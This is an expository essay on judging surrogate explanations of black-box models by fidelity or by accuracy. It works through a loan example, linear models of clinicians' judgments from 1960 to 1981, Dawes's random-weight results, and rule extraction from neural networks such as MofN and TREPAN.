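# Fidelity or accuracy: how explanations of black-box models should be judged

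## Black boxes, surrogates and the two ways to score them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to help people understand the outputs of complicated predictive models. A predictive model is a procedure that uses facts about a case to make a forecast. A lender's model, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history (its *features*) to forecast whether she will repay a loan. The *outcome* is whether she actually repays.

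People rarely write such models by hand. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its forecasts fit the lender's records of past loans whose outcomes are known. The result can be a short formula or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Such a network is called a *black box* because even its builders can't follow how it gets from an application to a forecast.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for anyone to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is proprietary. Its formula might not be very complicated, but the effect on the defendant is much the same. A human expert can also be a black box, and the earliest studies in this field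 were about human judges.

### Surrogates

A *surrogate* is a simpler model offered as an explanation of a black box. It is readable and gives nearly the same outputs as the black box, so people can study it instead of the black box's internal workings.

Few kinds of model count as readable. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a flow chart of tests. The first test might be whether the applicant earns more than $40,000. Each answer leads to another test or to a verdict, so each applicant follows a single path. A rule list is an ordered list of statements such as "if she missed a payment last year and owes more than half her income, reject", and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case. A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results,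 for example by adding points for each year in the same job and subtracting points for each missed payment. Any of these becomes unreadable if it grows large enough, so researchers track the depth of the tree, the number of rules or the number of non-zero weights, though these are rough measures of how hard a model is to understand.

To build a surrogate, an analyst runs a set of cases through the black box, records the outputs, and trains a simple model to predict them. She doesn't need to know what happened to the applicants. If she does know, she can train the same kind of model on the same cases, using the actual outcomes as the target instead of the black box's outputs. The result is an *interpretable model*, which is readable and makes its own forecasts without relying on a black box.

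In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues used matured loans from 2007 to 2011 from Lending Club, an online lender that publishes a risk rating for each loan it finances. They trained one readable model on the company's ratings and another of the same form on the actual defaults, then compared the two models.

The surrogates described so far are *global*, meaning that one tree or formula approximates the black box over all cases. A *local* surrogate covers only cases close to a given one. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) write in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* that a global method aims to explain the "overall logic" of the box, and a local one the reasons for a specific decision. To build a local surrogate, the analyst typically generates many slight variations on one application, with the income a little higher or the debts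 a little lower, runs them all through the box, and fits a simple formula to the results. A short formula can approximate the box well in a small region even if no formula of that length could do so everywhere.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate small enough to read will seldom match a complicated black box on every case, and researchers generally don't require it to, as *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) notes. It therefore needs a score, which can measure either fidelity or accuracy.

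*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the black box's outputs on a stated set of cases. *Accuracy* is how well a predictor's outputs agree with the outcome on cases that played no part in its training. Write b(x) for the black box's output on case x, g(x) for the surrogate's output, and y for the outcome. With yes-or-no forecasts on n cases:

- fidelity of g = (number of cases where g(x) = b(x)) / n
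- accuracy of g = (number of cases where g(x) = y) / n

The arithmetic is the same and only the target changes. Guidotti and colleagues say this outright: to get fidelity, take the accuracy calculation and put the black box's prediction where the real value would go. (Fidelity in this sense concerns outputs alone. Whether the surrogate also uses the inputs as the box does is a further matter, *internal fidelity*.)

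Forecasts are often numbers, such as a price or a probability, and then a common measure is R²:

R²(g, t) = 1 − Σ(t − g(x))² / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the target, t̄ is its average, and the sums run over the cases. An R² of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average; the score can also be negative. R² measures fidelity when the target is b(x) and accuracy when it is y. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use R² to score explanations against each target. Researchers have long borrowed measures from prediction to evaluate explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 references that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, using measures that include the accuracy score, mean squared error and correlation.

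Neither score means much when computed on the training cases. A model that had memorised its training records would score perfectly on them but might be useless on the next applicant. *Cross-validation*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, calls testing on the training data "a methodological mistake". The remedy is to set some cases aside before training, called *held-out* cases, and compute the score only on those. Practice is looser for fidelity than for accuracy. Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as a comparison on the same instances used to train the surrogate, which can inflate the score.

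The two scores also require different data. Accuracy requires real cases with known outcomes, which in lending take years to arrive and never arrive for applicants the lender turned down. Fidelity requires only the black box, which will return an output for any input, including an invented one, so the analyst has to decide which cases count. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows how much this decision affects the score. Burger trained a neural network on an artificial two-class problem and fitted local surrogates around 50 points where the network was nearly undecided. Over the whole cloud of generated cases around each point, the average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054. Close to the point itself, which is what a local explanation is about, the gap was 0.109, about twice as large. In a separate test on census records, about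 73% of the cases that a common sampling method generated broke physical limits, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative, so a fidelity score on those cases measures how closely the surrogate matches the black box on people who could not exist.

### One hundred loans

Suppose, as a trial, a lender grants 100 held-out applications regardless of what its black box predicts, then waits to see how the loans turn out. The black box is right on 90 of them. An analyst has two surrogates for this black box.

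Surrogate A agrees with the box on 95 applications and disagrees on 5. The box is right on 4 of those 5 and wrong on 1. Surrogate B agrees with the box on 88 applications and disagrees on 12. The box is right on 4 of those 12 and wrong on 8. There are only two possible answers, repayment or default, so a surrogate that disagrees with a wrong forecast must be right. Since the box is right on 90 applications overall, A is right on 90 − 4 + 1 = 87 and B on 90 − 4 + 8 = 94.

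| | Black box | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the black box (fidelity) | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| Right, among the 90 the box got right | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| Right, among the 10 the box got wrong | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Right in all (accuracy) | 90 | 87 | 94 |

A is the better explanation by fidelity, 95 to 88, but B is better by accuracy, 94 to 87. The two surrogates do equally well on the 90 applications that the box got right, so both gaps come from the 10 it got wrong. A repeats nine of those mistakes and B repeats two, so A's seven-point lead in fidelity consists entirely of copied errors.

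The same calculation works for any yes-or-no forecast. The surrogate's accuracy equals the black box's accuracy, minus the share of cases where the surrogate departs from a right answer, plus the share where it departs from a wrong one. The two accuracies can therefore differ by at most the share of cases on which the surrogate and the black box disagree, which is five percentage points for A and twelve for B. When fidelity is very high, the accuracies must be close.

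Fidelity and accuracy are less closely linked for numerical forecasts, because the surrogate's departures from the black box can add to the box's own errors. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but against the actual costs the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. Both models are linear, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 comes from training on the network's outputs instead of the actual costs. This is only one dataset and one small network, but it shows that a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can still be much less accurate than the network it imitates.

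Eshbaugh also found a surrogate that beat its black box, as B does. The network predicted California house prices and trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the linear surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network did. In the top tenth by income, outside the training range, the surrogate's typical error was smaller than the network's, by 0.086 on an error of 0.927. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it did not reveal the reversal.

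### What people want from an explanation

People want explanations of black-box models for different purposes. A bank may want to replace the black box with a model its staff can read. A regulator may want to audit it for errors. A rejected applicant may want to contest one decision. A researcher may want to learn about the world, for instance what makes borrowers default. Someone who works alongside the black box may want to predict what it will do. Researchers test this ability, which they call simulatability.

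Other writers divide the list differently. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* covers improving a model, justifying it and discovering insights. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates justification, contestability and *recourse*, meaning advice on how to get a different decision next time.

Accuracy matters more when the surrogate is meant to replace the black box. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* uses French motor insurance policies to consider whether a traditional pricing formula, built as a surrogate for machine-learning models, would keep their predictive power. In an audit, a surrogate that corrects the black box's errors can be a drawback. Tan and colleagues compared two Lending Club models, one trained on actual defaults and the other on the company's ratings. In the first, a home mortgage raised the risk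 of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The corresponding effects were much smaller in the second. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings conservatively and with some delay. A surrogate that had corrected the ratings towards the actual defaults would have hidden this difference.

The applicant who contests a decision seems to need something from both sides. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) contrasts her with the applicant who seeks recourse, who accepts that she would not have repaid and wants to know what to change. The applicant who contests the rejection maintains that she would have repaid and that the decision was therefore wrong. She has to know what the box did, and she also needs evidence that it was wrong about her. Freiesleben and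 colleagues argue that standard explanations, even combined with human intuition, reveal at most that the model errs somewhere among cases like hers.

On one view, fidelity is what makes a surrogate an explanation. The surrogate is supposed to describe the black box, including its errors. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which evaluates local surrogates, treats it as obvious that their primary goal is to be faithful to the black box. Burger accepts that a good surrogate may therefore reproduce the box's errors and spurious relationships, and concludes that accuracy needs to be assessed separately. Anyone who holds this view will choose surrogate A, and will count B's seven extra correct forecasts as errors in describing the box.

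On the opposing view, the black box is only a means of forecasting repayment, so a readable model that forecasts repayment better is worth more than one that faithfully copies the black box's mistakes. Eshbaugh gives a cautious version, in which high fidelity is informative about the model but not necessarily about what makes predictions succeed. Rudin goes much further. She objects partly that surrogates are not faithful enough, but for high-stakes decisions she recommends replacing both the black box and its surrogate with an interpretable model trained on the outcome. Someone who judges by accuracy will choose surrogate B, and may then question whether the lender still needs the black box.

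## Linear models of human judges, 1960 to 1981

Psychologists faced the choice between surrogates A and B long before anyone had a neural network to explain. Their black box was a clinician who diagnoses patients from test results. Her reasoning can't be observed, and her own account of it may be wrong. Around 1960, psychologists began fitting simple formulas to clinicians' decisions to describe them. Ten years later they had evidence that such a formula often predicts the outcome slightly better than the clinician it copies.

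### Describing a judge with a formula

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, laid out the method. The psychologist reduces each case to the same few numbers, shows the cases to a judge and records her judgments. He then runs a linear regression, a standard procedure that finds the weights which bring a weighted sum as close as possible to a target:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A_kX_k

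J is the judgment, the X's are the pieces of information (psychologists call them *cues*; they are the same as features), and the A's are the weights. The equation does not include the real outcome. The model is a global surrogate trained on a person's outputs.

Hoffman evaluated models by their fidelity. He argued that a judge's private experience cannot be observed and that measurements of the brain had so far explained little. He therefore used "mental process" to mean only the function that connects the information to the judgment, and he considered the process "adequately described" when a model predicts the judgments well.

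By that test the formulas did well. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues. The formula for one judge correlated .948 with his ratings, and the formula for the other correlated .829. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Several days later both judges rated the same people again, and their new ratings correlated only .876 and .836 with their old ones. No formula can predict the part of a rating that changes from one week to the next, so Hoffman corrected for it by dividing each formula's correlation by the square root of the judge's own consistency. The first judge's corrected figure was just over 1, so a weighted sum accounted for essentially everything stable in his ratings. The second judge's was .907, which leaves 17.7% of the stable variation unexplained.

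One psychologist in Hoffman's paper gave a long account of how he judged people's sociability from eight personality scales. He said that some scales counted only when they were extreme and that others worked in pairs. Hoffman built a model to match this description, using curves and products of scales. It correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated .91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

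The psychologist was not necessarily just adding up scores. Hoffman had written earlier in the paper that even if a model predicted every judgment perfectly, nobody could conclude that it had "discovered" the mental process. Suppose the formula X + Y reproduces a judge's ratings. When the cues are positive, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY reproduces them equally well, because it equals X + Y. The ratings are therefore no evidence for one formula over the other as an account of what the judge did.

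This is why Hoffman called the models *paramorphic*, a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a test of their composition alone can't tell them apart. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite, and Hoffman thought a formula might be related to a judge in the same way. In the terms of the previous section, he claimed fidelity for his formulas but not internal fidelity. He didn't consider this a defect, since he thought a scientific model need not resemble the "actual" state of affairs inside the person.

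He also showed how badly the weights can mislead. Suppose one cue correlates .400 with the judgments, and a second correlates 0 with the judgments but .707 with the first cue. Regression gives the first cue a weight of .800 and the second a weight of −.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman's remedy was to calculate a *relative weight* for each cue. This is the cue's regression weight (with all variables on a common scale) multiplied by its correlation with the judgments, then divided by R², the share of the variation in the judgments that the formula explains. Here the relative weights are 1 and 0, which is more sensible. But a relative weight still describes the pattern in the judgments, and the mineral analogy applies to it too.

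### The lens model equation

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked how well a linear model of a judge would predict the actual outcome. In one of his examples, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to estimate from a telephone interview how likely a caller is to die by suicide. The centre could fit a formula to past callers' outcomes if it had good records of them, but it learns of outcomes only occasionally. The question is whether anyone can improve the psychologist's forecasts without more outcome data.

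Goldberg thought a formula fitted to a psychologist's past judgments could forecast more accurately than the psychologist, because people are inconsistent. The psychologist gets tired, bored, ill and distracted, and he won't always give the same answer to the same facts. These fluctuations can only make his forecasts worse. The formula weighs the cues as he usually does, and applies the same weights every time. But it loses anything valid he does that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two facts are alarming only in combination. The formula is more accurate than he is if it gains more from consistency than it loses from simplification.

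To compare the gain with the loss, Goldberg used the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model a person sees the thing to be judged only through cues, as if through a lens. The Brunswik Society (2025) illustrates it with weather forecasting, where today's temperature is available to the forecaster and tomorrow's weather has to be inferred. The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judgments. The results fit together in the *lens model equation*:

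r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. The e stands for environment.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them. The s stands for subject. This is the fidelity of the surrogate.
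- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weighs the cues roughly as the outcome requires.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave over. It is positive when the judge tends to depart from her formula in the cases where the outcome departs from its own formula, and in the same direction.

The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any judge on the cases used to fit the two regressions. To get the accuracy of the surrogate, which Goldberg called r_m, replace the judge with her own formula. A weighted sum predicts itself perfectly, so R_s becomes 1 and the second half of the equation vanishes:

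r_m = G·R_e

Fidelity has dropped out. Two judges with the same G facing the same task will have equally accurate surrogates, even if one surrogate matches its judge closely and the other doesn't. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the surrogate's gives the advantage of the copy:

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The first term is what the surrogate gains by consistently following the judge's own weights, and the second is what it loses by being only a weighted sum.

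### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients whom the institutions had clearly diagnosed as either psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (disturbed but still in touch with it). Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields eleven scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked the task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on subtle patterns among the scores, which should be hard to capture with a weighted sum.

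Goldberg fitted a formula with eleven weights to each psychologist's ratings. He also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists to make a composite judge, and fitted a formula to those averages.

| | Typical judge | Composite of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | .68 | .72 |
| R_e | .46 | .46 |
| R_s | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
| Accuracy of the judge (r_a) | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the model (r_m) | .31 | .33 |

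For the typical judge, the model's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. The judge's own accuracy is the sum of a linear part, .68 × .46 × .77 = .241, and a nonlinear part, .08 × .89 × .64 = .046, which comes to .287. Goldberg measured .28; the figures don't match exactly because those in the table are rounded averages over 29 people. The model gains about .072 from consistency and loses about .046 by ignoring the nonlinear part, so it is slightly more accurate than the judge.

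The improvement was small, but the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases, and no psychologist beat his model by a sizeable margin.

The formula's advantage disappears for the composite judge. The 29 psychologists were tired or distracted at different moments, so when Goldberg averaged their ratings, most of the fluctuations cancelled out. R_s rose from .77 to .89, and the gain from consistency fell to about .036. The loss from discarding what the psychologists had validly noticed beyond a weighted sum rose slightly, to about .052, and now exceeded the gain. It rose because those valid observations survived the averaging and, with less noise around them, correlated better with the outcome.

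The two results can be put in one expression. Set the gain equal to the loss, and solve for the value of C at which the judge and the model tie:

C = (G·R_e / √(1−R_e²)) · √((1−R_s) / (1+R_s))

The typical judge needed a C above .13 to beat the model but had a C of .08, so the model was more accurate. The composite judge needed a C above .09 and had .13, so it beat its model. The required C falls as R_s rises, so the original needs less real nonlinear skill to beat a more faithful surrogate.

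Averaging the psychologists' judgments cancels their consistent individual biases as well as errors from fatigue. If one psychologist always reads too much into a high paranoia score and another always reads too little, their errors offset each other. Goldberg's composite can't separate such biases from day-to-day noise, a distinction that will matter when the black box is a neural network.

For all the figures so far, Goldberg tested the formulas on the same cases he had fitted them to. He also fitted each formula to part of the sample and compared it with its psychologist on the rest. When he fitted the formulas to half of the patients, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons. This fell to 79% when he used a seventh of the patients (123) and 72% when he used a tenth (86). In the clinic where the psychologists were most accurate, which had 200 patients, all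 29 formulas were more accurate than their psychologists when he fitted and tested them on the same cases. When he fitted them to only 33 of those patients, 62% were. So the result holds on new cases, though fitting a formula takes a reasonable number of judgments.

The surrogate was not the best formula available. Goldberg had earlier used the actual diagnoses to work out a rule that adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two others. This rule reached .44, compared with .43 for the most accurate surrogate and .39 for the most accurate psychologist. Goldberg proposed the surrogate only for situations without usable outcomes, where nobody can tell which judge to copy either. High fidelity did not identify the better judges, because he found no relationship between how well the formulas fitted the judges and how accurate the judges were.

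A surrogate also keeps the mistakes that a judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning about this from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing. If judges share a misconception about some piece of information, they will weigh it wrongly, and so will a formula fitted to their decisions. This would be a serious drawback if the surrogate were replacing the judge, but an auditor might welcome it, because the surrogate would show her the judge's systematic errors with much of the random error removed.

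### Random weights do about as well

Psychologists used the term *bootstrapping* for replacing a judge with a model of the judge. (The statistical method of the same name is unrelated.) The accepted explanation was that the formula captures the judge's expertise and leaves out her inconsistency. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Goldberg's group in Oregon, had published this explanation in 1971. He quoted his own account of it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) and wrote that he had been wrong.

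Dawes changed his mind after an experiment that he had at first thought too absurd to try. If a surrogate succeeds because it contains the judge's expertise, its weights should work better than random ones. So a research assistant gave each cue a random weight, using only knowledge of the cue's direction, for example that higher test scores go with better grades. They built 10,000 such formulas for each task, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) revisits the same five tasks. The table gives each method's average correlation with the outcome.

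| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
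| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights beat the judges on four tasks and tied with them on the fifth. They did about as well as the models of the judges, better on three tasks and worse on two. Equal weights beat the models of the judges on all five tasks. They even beat weights fitted to the outcomes on three tasks, because there were too few students to estimate the best weights reliably.

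The reason is that moderate changes in the weights don't change a weighted sum very much. If two cues, X and Y, are unrelated, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double still produce outputs that correlate .80. The correlation is higher if the cues rise and fall together, as test scores and grades tend to. Dawes borrowed the term *flat maximum* for the fact that accuracy hardly changes near the best weights. A judge who knows which cues matter and in which direction will yield weights in this flat region, and so will most random draws.

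Noise can still explain part of the result, since random weights, once drawn, are as consistent as any other formula and also avoid the judge's off days. But the result contradicts the idea that the surrogate outperforms the judge because it has captured her particular expertise. People do contribute by choosing the cues and their direction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared hiring experts with several weighting schemes across 847 people in three datasets and found that consistently applied random weights reliably outperformed the experts.

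Dawes's table shows a problem with judging explanations by accuracy alone. Someone who wanted to explain how the Illinois students predicted grades, and chose the most accurate formula, would pick equal weights (.60) over the model of the students (.50). The equal weights forecast grades very well, but they were not derived from the students' predictions, so there is no evidence that they describe what the students were doing.

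This also weakens fidelity as a test of an explanation. If weighted sums with quite different weights give similar outputs, several of them will match a judge fairly well, so a good match is little evidence of which weights she used. Dawes concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily. His verdict was harsher than Hoffman's, but both were responding to the fact that very different processes can produce nearly the same numbers.

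### How often the copy wins

In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published exception, and it came from lending. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the models of the officers were right about 72%. Goldberg then noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their loan officers, where Libby had found 77% of the officers ahead. So the exception depended on how the analyst had prepared the cues. (The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, was right about 80% of the firms.)

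In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the results of earlier studies with psychologically plausible assumptions about how the quantities in a judgment task are related. He concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so someone with no outcome data could still use it and expect better forecasts. He also compared bootstrapping models with equal-weight models, but did not find general conditions under which one outperforms the other.

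Later reviews mostly support the claim that linear models of judges are slightly more accurate than the judges. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected results from 259 judgment tasks. The judges' average accuracy was .55 and that of their models was .64. The models had a larger advantage over people with less expertise and over people who had no chance to learn the task. These figures come from applying the lens model equation to past data, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a model's accuracy can only really be tested on new cases.

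Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, were stricter about which studies to include, leaving out those in which the judges got feedback, since people in real jobs seldom get it. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The average gain in correlation was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13, and it was positive in 42 of the 52 tasks. For novices it was .12. For experts it was only .03, with an interval from −.07 to .10, so these data leave open whether a model of an expert usually beats the expert. The gain varied widely between tasks. In one, students interviewed other students and then predicted their scores on an attitude scale, and the models of these judges beat them by .73. There was no gain for meteorologists who forecast temperature and rainfall, and clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models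 by about .15.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, which raised the average gain to .23. They could make this correction for only some of the studies, and it reversed the pattern for expertise, so that experts gained more than novices. The uncorrected .07 is a better guide to what someone who tried the method would see.

Newer experimental evidence also comes from *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,440 Americans estimated the average monthly high temperatures of cities around the world without feedback. Models trained on the estimates were more accurate than the estimates. The improvement was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed and the participants knew least.

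### What a surrogate of a network could filter out

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so it lacks the noise from tiredness and boredom that Goldberg blamed for the judge's lower accuracy. A surrogate of a network therefore seems to have no such noise to remove.

The lens model equation contains no term for noise. R_s falls below 1 whenever a weighted sum fails to reproduce the outputs, whatever the cause. For Hoffman's second judge, the causes were his inconsistency and the 17.7% of stable variation that the formula missed. A network is consistent, so its R_s falls below 1 only when part of its fixed response to the features cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. If that part is unrelated to the outcome, a linear surrogate will predict the outcome more accurately than the network because it leaves that part out.

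Suppose a network forecasts loan losses and, using invented figures, G is .95, R_e is .80 and R_s is .90. The surrogate's accuracy is .95 × .80, or .76. If C is .10, the network's accuracy is .71, so the surrogate is more accurate. If C is .50, the network's accuracy is .81, so the surrogate is less accurate. They tie when C is about .29, so which one is more accurate in this example depends on how well the network's departures from a weighted sum track the real outcome.

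The combinations of features that a well-trained network uses should usually predict the outcome, because the learning algorithm rewards the network for finding ones that do. A clinician, by contrast, may rarely find out whether she was right. Eshbaugh's insurance network, from the previous section, is consistent with this, since its linear surrogate matched it closely but was much less accurate than the network.

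C will be low when the network has learned coincidences in its training data. Suppose that three of the lender's past borrowers had the same unusual job, lived in the same district and defaulted for unrelated reasons. A flexible network may mark down everyone with that job and district. It will do so every time, so the error resembles that of the psychologist who always overrates the paranoia score, and is not noise in Goldberg's sense. The combination has no bearing on whether the next such borrower repays, and a formula too short to express it will leave it out. Such a formula can therefore be more accurate than the network, as several researchers found in the 1990s with rules they extracted from neural networks.

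Goldberg's method can also test this version of the noise explanation. A researcher could train many networks on different samples of past loans and average their forecasts. Each network will have learned different chance patterns, and the average should cancel most of them, just as the composite judge cancelled the psychologists' quirks. If the surrogate outperformed the network because it filtered out chance patterns, its advantage should shrink or vanish against the average.

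The analogy is weaker in another respect. When Dawes explained bootstrapping in 1971, he required that the judge's lapses not be systematically related to the cues. Lapses caused by a headache meet this condition, because the headache doesn't depend on which patient the judge is seeing. A network's departures from a formula never meet it, because the network computes them only from the features. Some of these departures will be accidents of training and others will reflect real patterns among borrowers, and a linear surrogate discards both.

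Dawes's random weights suggest that a surrogate may be more accurate than its network merely because the task suits a simple formula, in which case the network contributed nothing special to it. Training the same kind of formula directly on the outcomes and comparing its accuracy with the surrogate's would test this. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the formula trained on actual costs was more accurate than the surrogate. The suicide prevention centre couldn't have run this comparison because it had too few outcomes, which was the whole reason for modelling the psychologist. A lender who has trained a network on past loans can run it, because the lender already has the outcomes.

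## Extracting rules from neural networks, 1988 to 2003

Computer scientists began building surrogates of neural networks in the late 1980s, mostly using rules instead of weighted sums. Networks were then competing with *expert systems*, programs that reason from rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". An expert system can justify a diagnosis by listing the rules it used. In 1988 Stephen Gallant proposed storing such a system's knowledge in a trained network. A network has no rules to list, so he added a routine that derived some from a simple network. Zhou (2004) traces the field to this routine in *Rule Extraction*.

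Later researchers had further reasons for wanting rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that people might never make full use of networks that nobody could explain. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), hoped extraction would also lead to scientific discoveries, since a network may pick up relationships in the data that no one had noticed. Extraction was needed mainly because networks predicted better on many problems than decision trees trained on the same data, and researchers wanted that accuracy in a form they could read.

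### Reading the network unit by unit

Andrews and colleagues sorted extraction methods by how much of the network's interior they use. *Decompositional* methods use the weights of each unit to turn it into a rule, then combine the rules. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. A few methods mix the two. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and kept this division.

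In the networks that early decompositional methods handled, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), give the example of a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the inputs, A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. If at least two of the strong inputs are on, the total is at least 12.2 and the unit switches on. If at most one is on, the four weak inputs can raise the total to only 10.5, and the unit stays off. The weak inputs never change the result, so the unit reduces to a single rule: it is on if at least two of A, C and F are on.

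The simplest way to find such rules is to search every combination of inputs for those that guarantee the unit will switch on. But a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, so the full search soon becomes impossible. Shortened searches tend to produce long, repetitive lists, and on one problem such a search gave 322 rules with a total of 1,582 conditions. Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, groups inputs with similar weights, gives each group its average weight, drops the groups that make no difference and retunes the thresholds. It then writes each unit as a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

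MofN needed a network built from existing rules. Towell and Shavlik took rules from the biological literature, encoded them in a network and then trained it, so each unit started with a known meaning and mostly kept it. The units of an ordinary network don't start with known meanings, and they can take values between on and off.

### Querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical, so it doesn't need the network's weights. It builds a decision tree by sending cases to the network and recording the outputs, so it works on any model that returns an output. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied it to networks that forecast exchange rates and controlled elevators.

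Like any surrogate, TREPAN trains on the network's answers instead of the true outcomes, so it aims only at fidelity. It grows the tree from the top, one node at a time. (A node is a point in the tree where a test or a verdict goes.) Conventional programs finish one branch before they start on the next, but TREPAN always expands the node with the most fidelity to gain. For each unfinished node n it calculates:

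f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. Another 10% reach a second node, where the tree and the network agree on 70%. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

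The algorithm needs cases that reach a node to choose a test for it. In conventional programs, every test divides the training cases again, so the tests near the bottom of the tree may rest on very few. TREPAN generates more cases by drawing a value for each feature at random. The values follow the pattern in the training data and meet the conditions that lead to the node, and the network labels each case. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

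TREPAN picks the single test that best separates the network's "repay" answers from its "default" answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. If the best test is whether the applicant missed a payment last year, the algorithm adds a second condition, perhaps that she owes more than half her income. It tries requiring at least one of the two and requiring both. Adding more conditions can produce a test such as "at least two of these four", which has the same M-of-N form as the rules Towell and Shavlik read from the weights.

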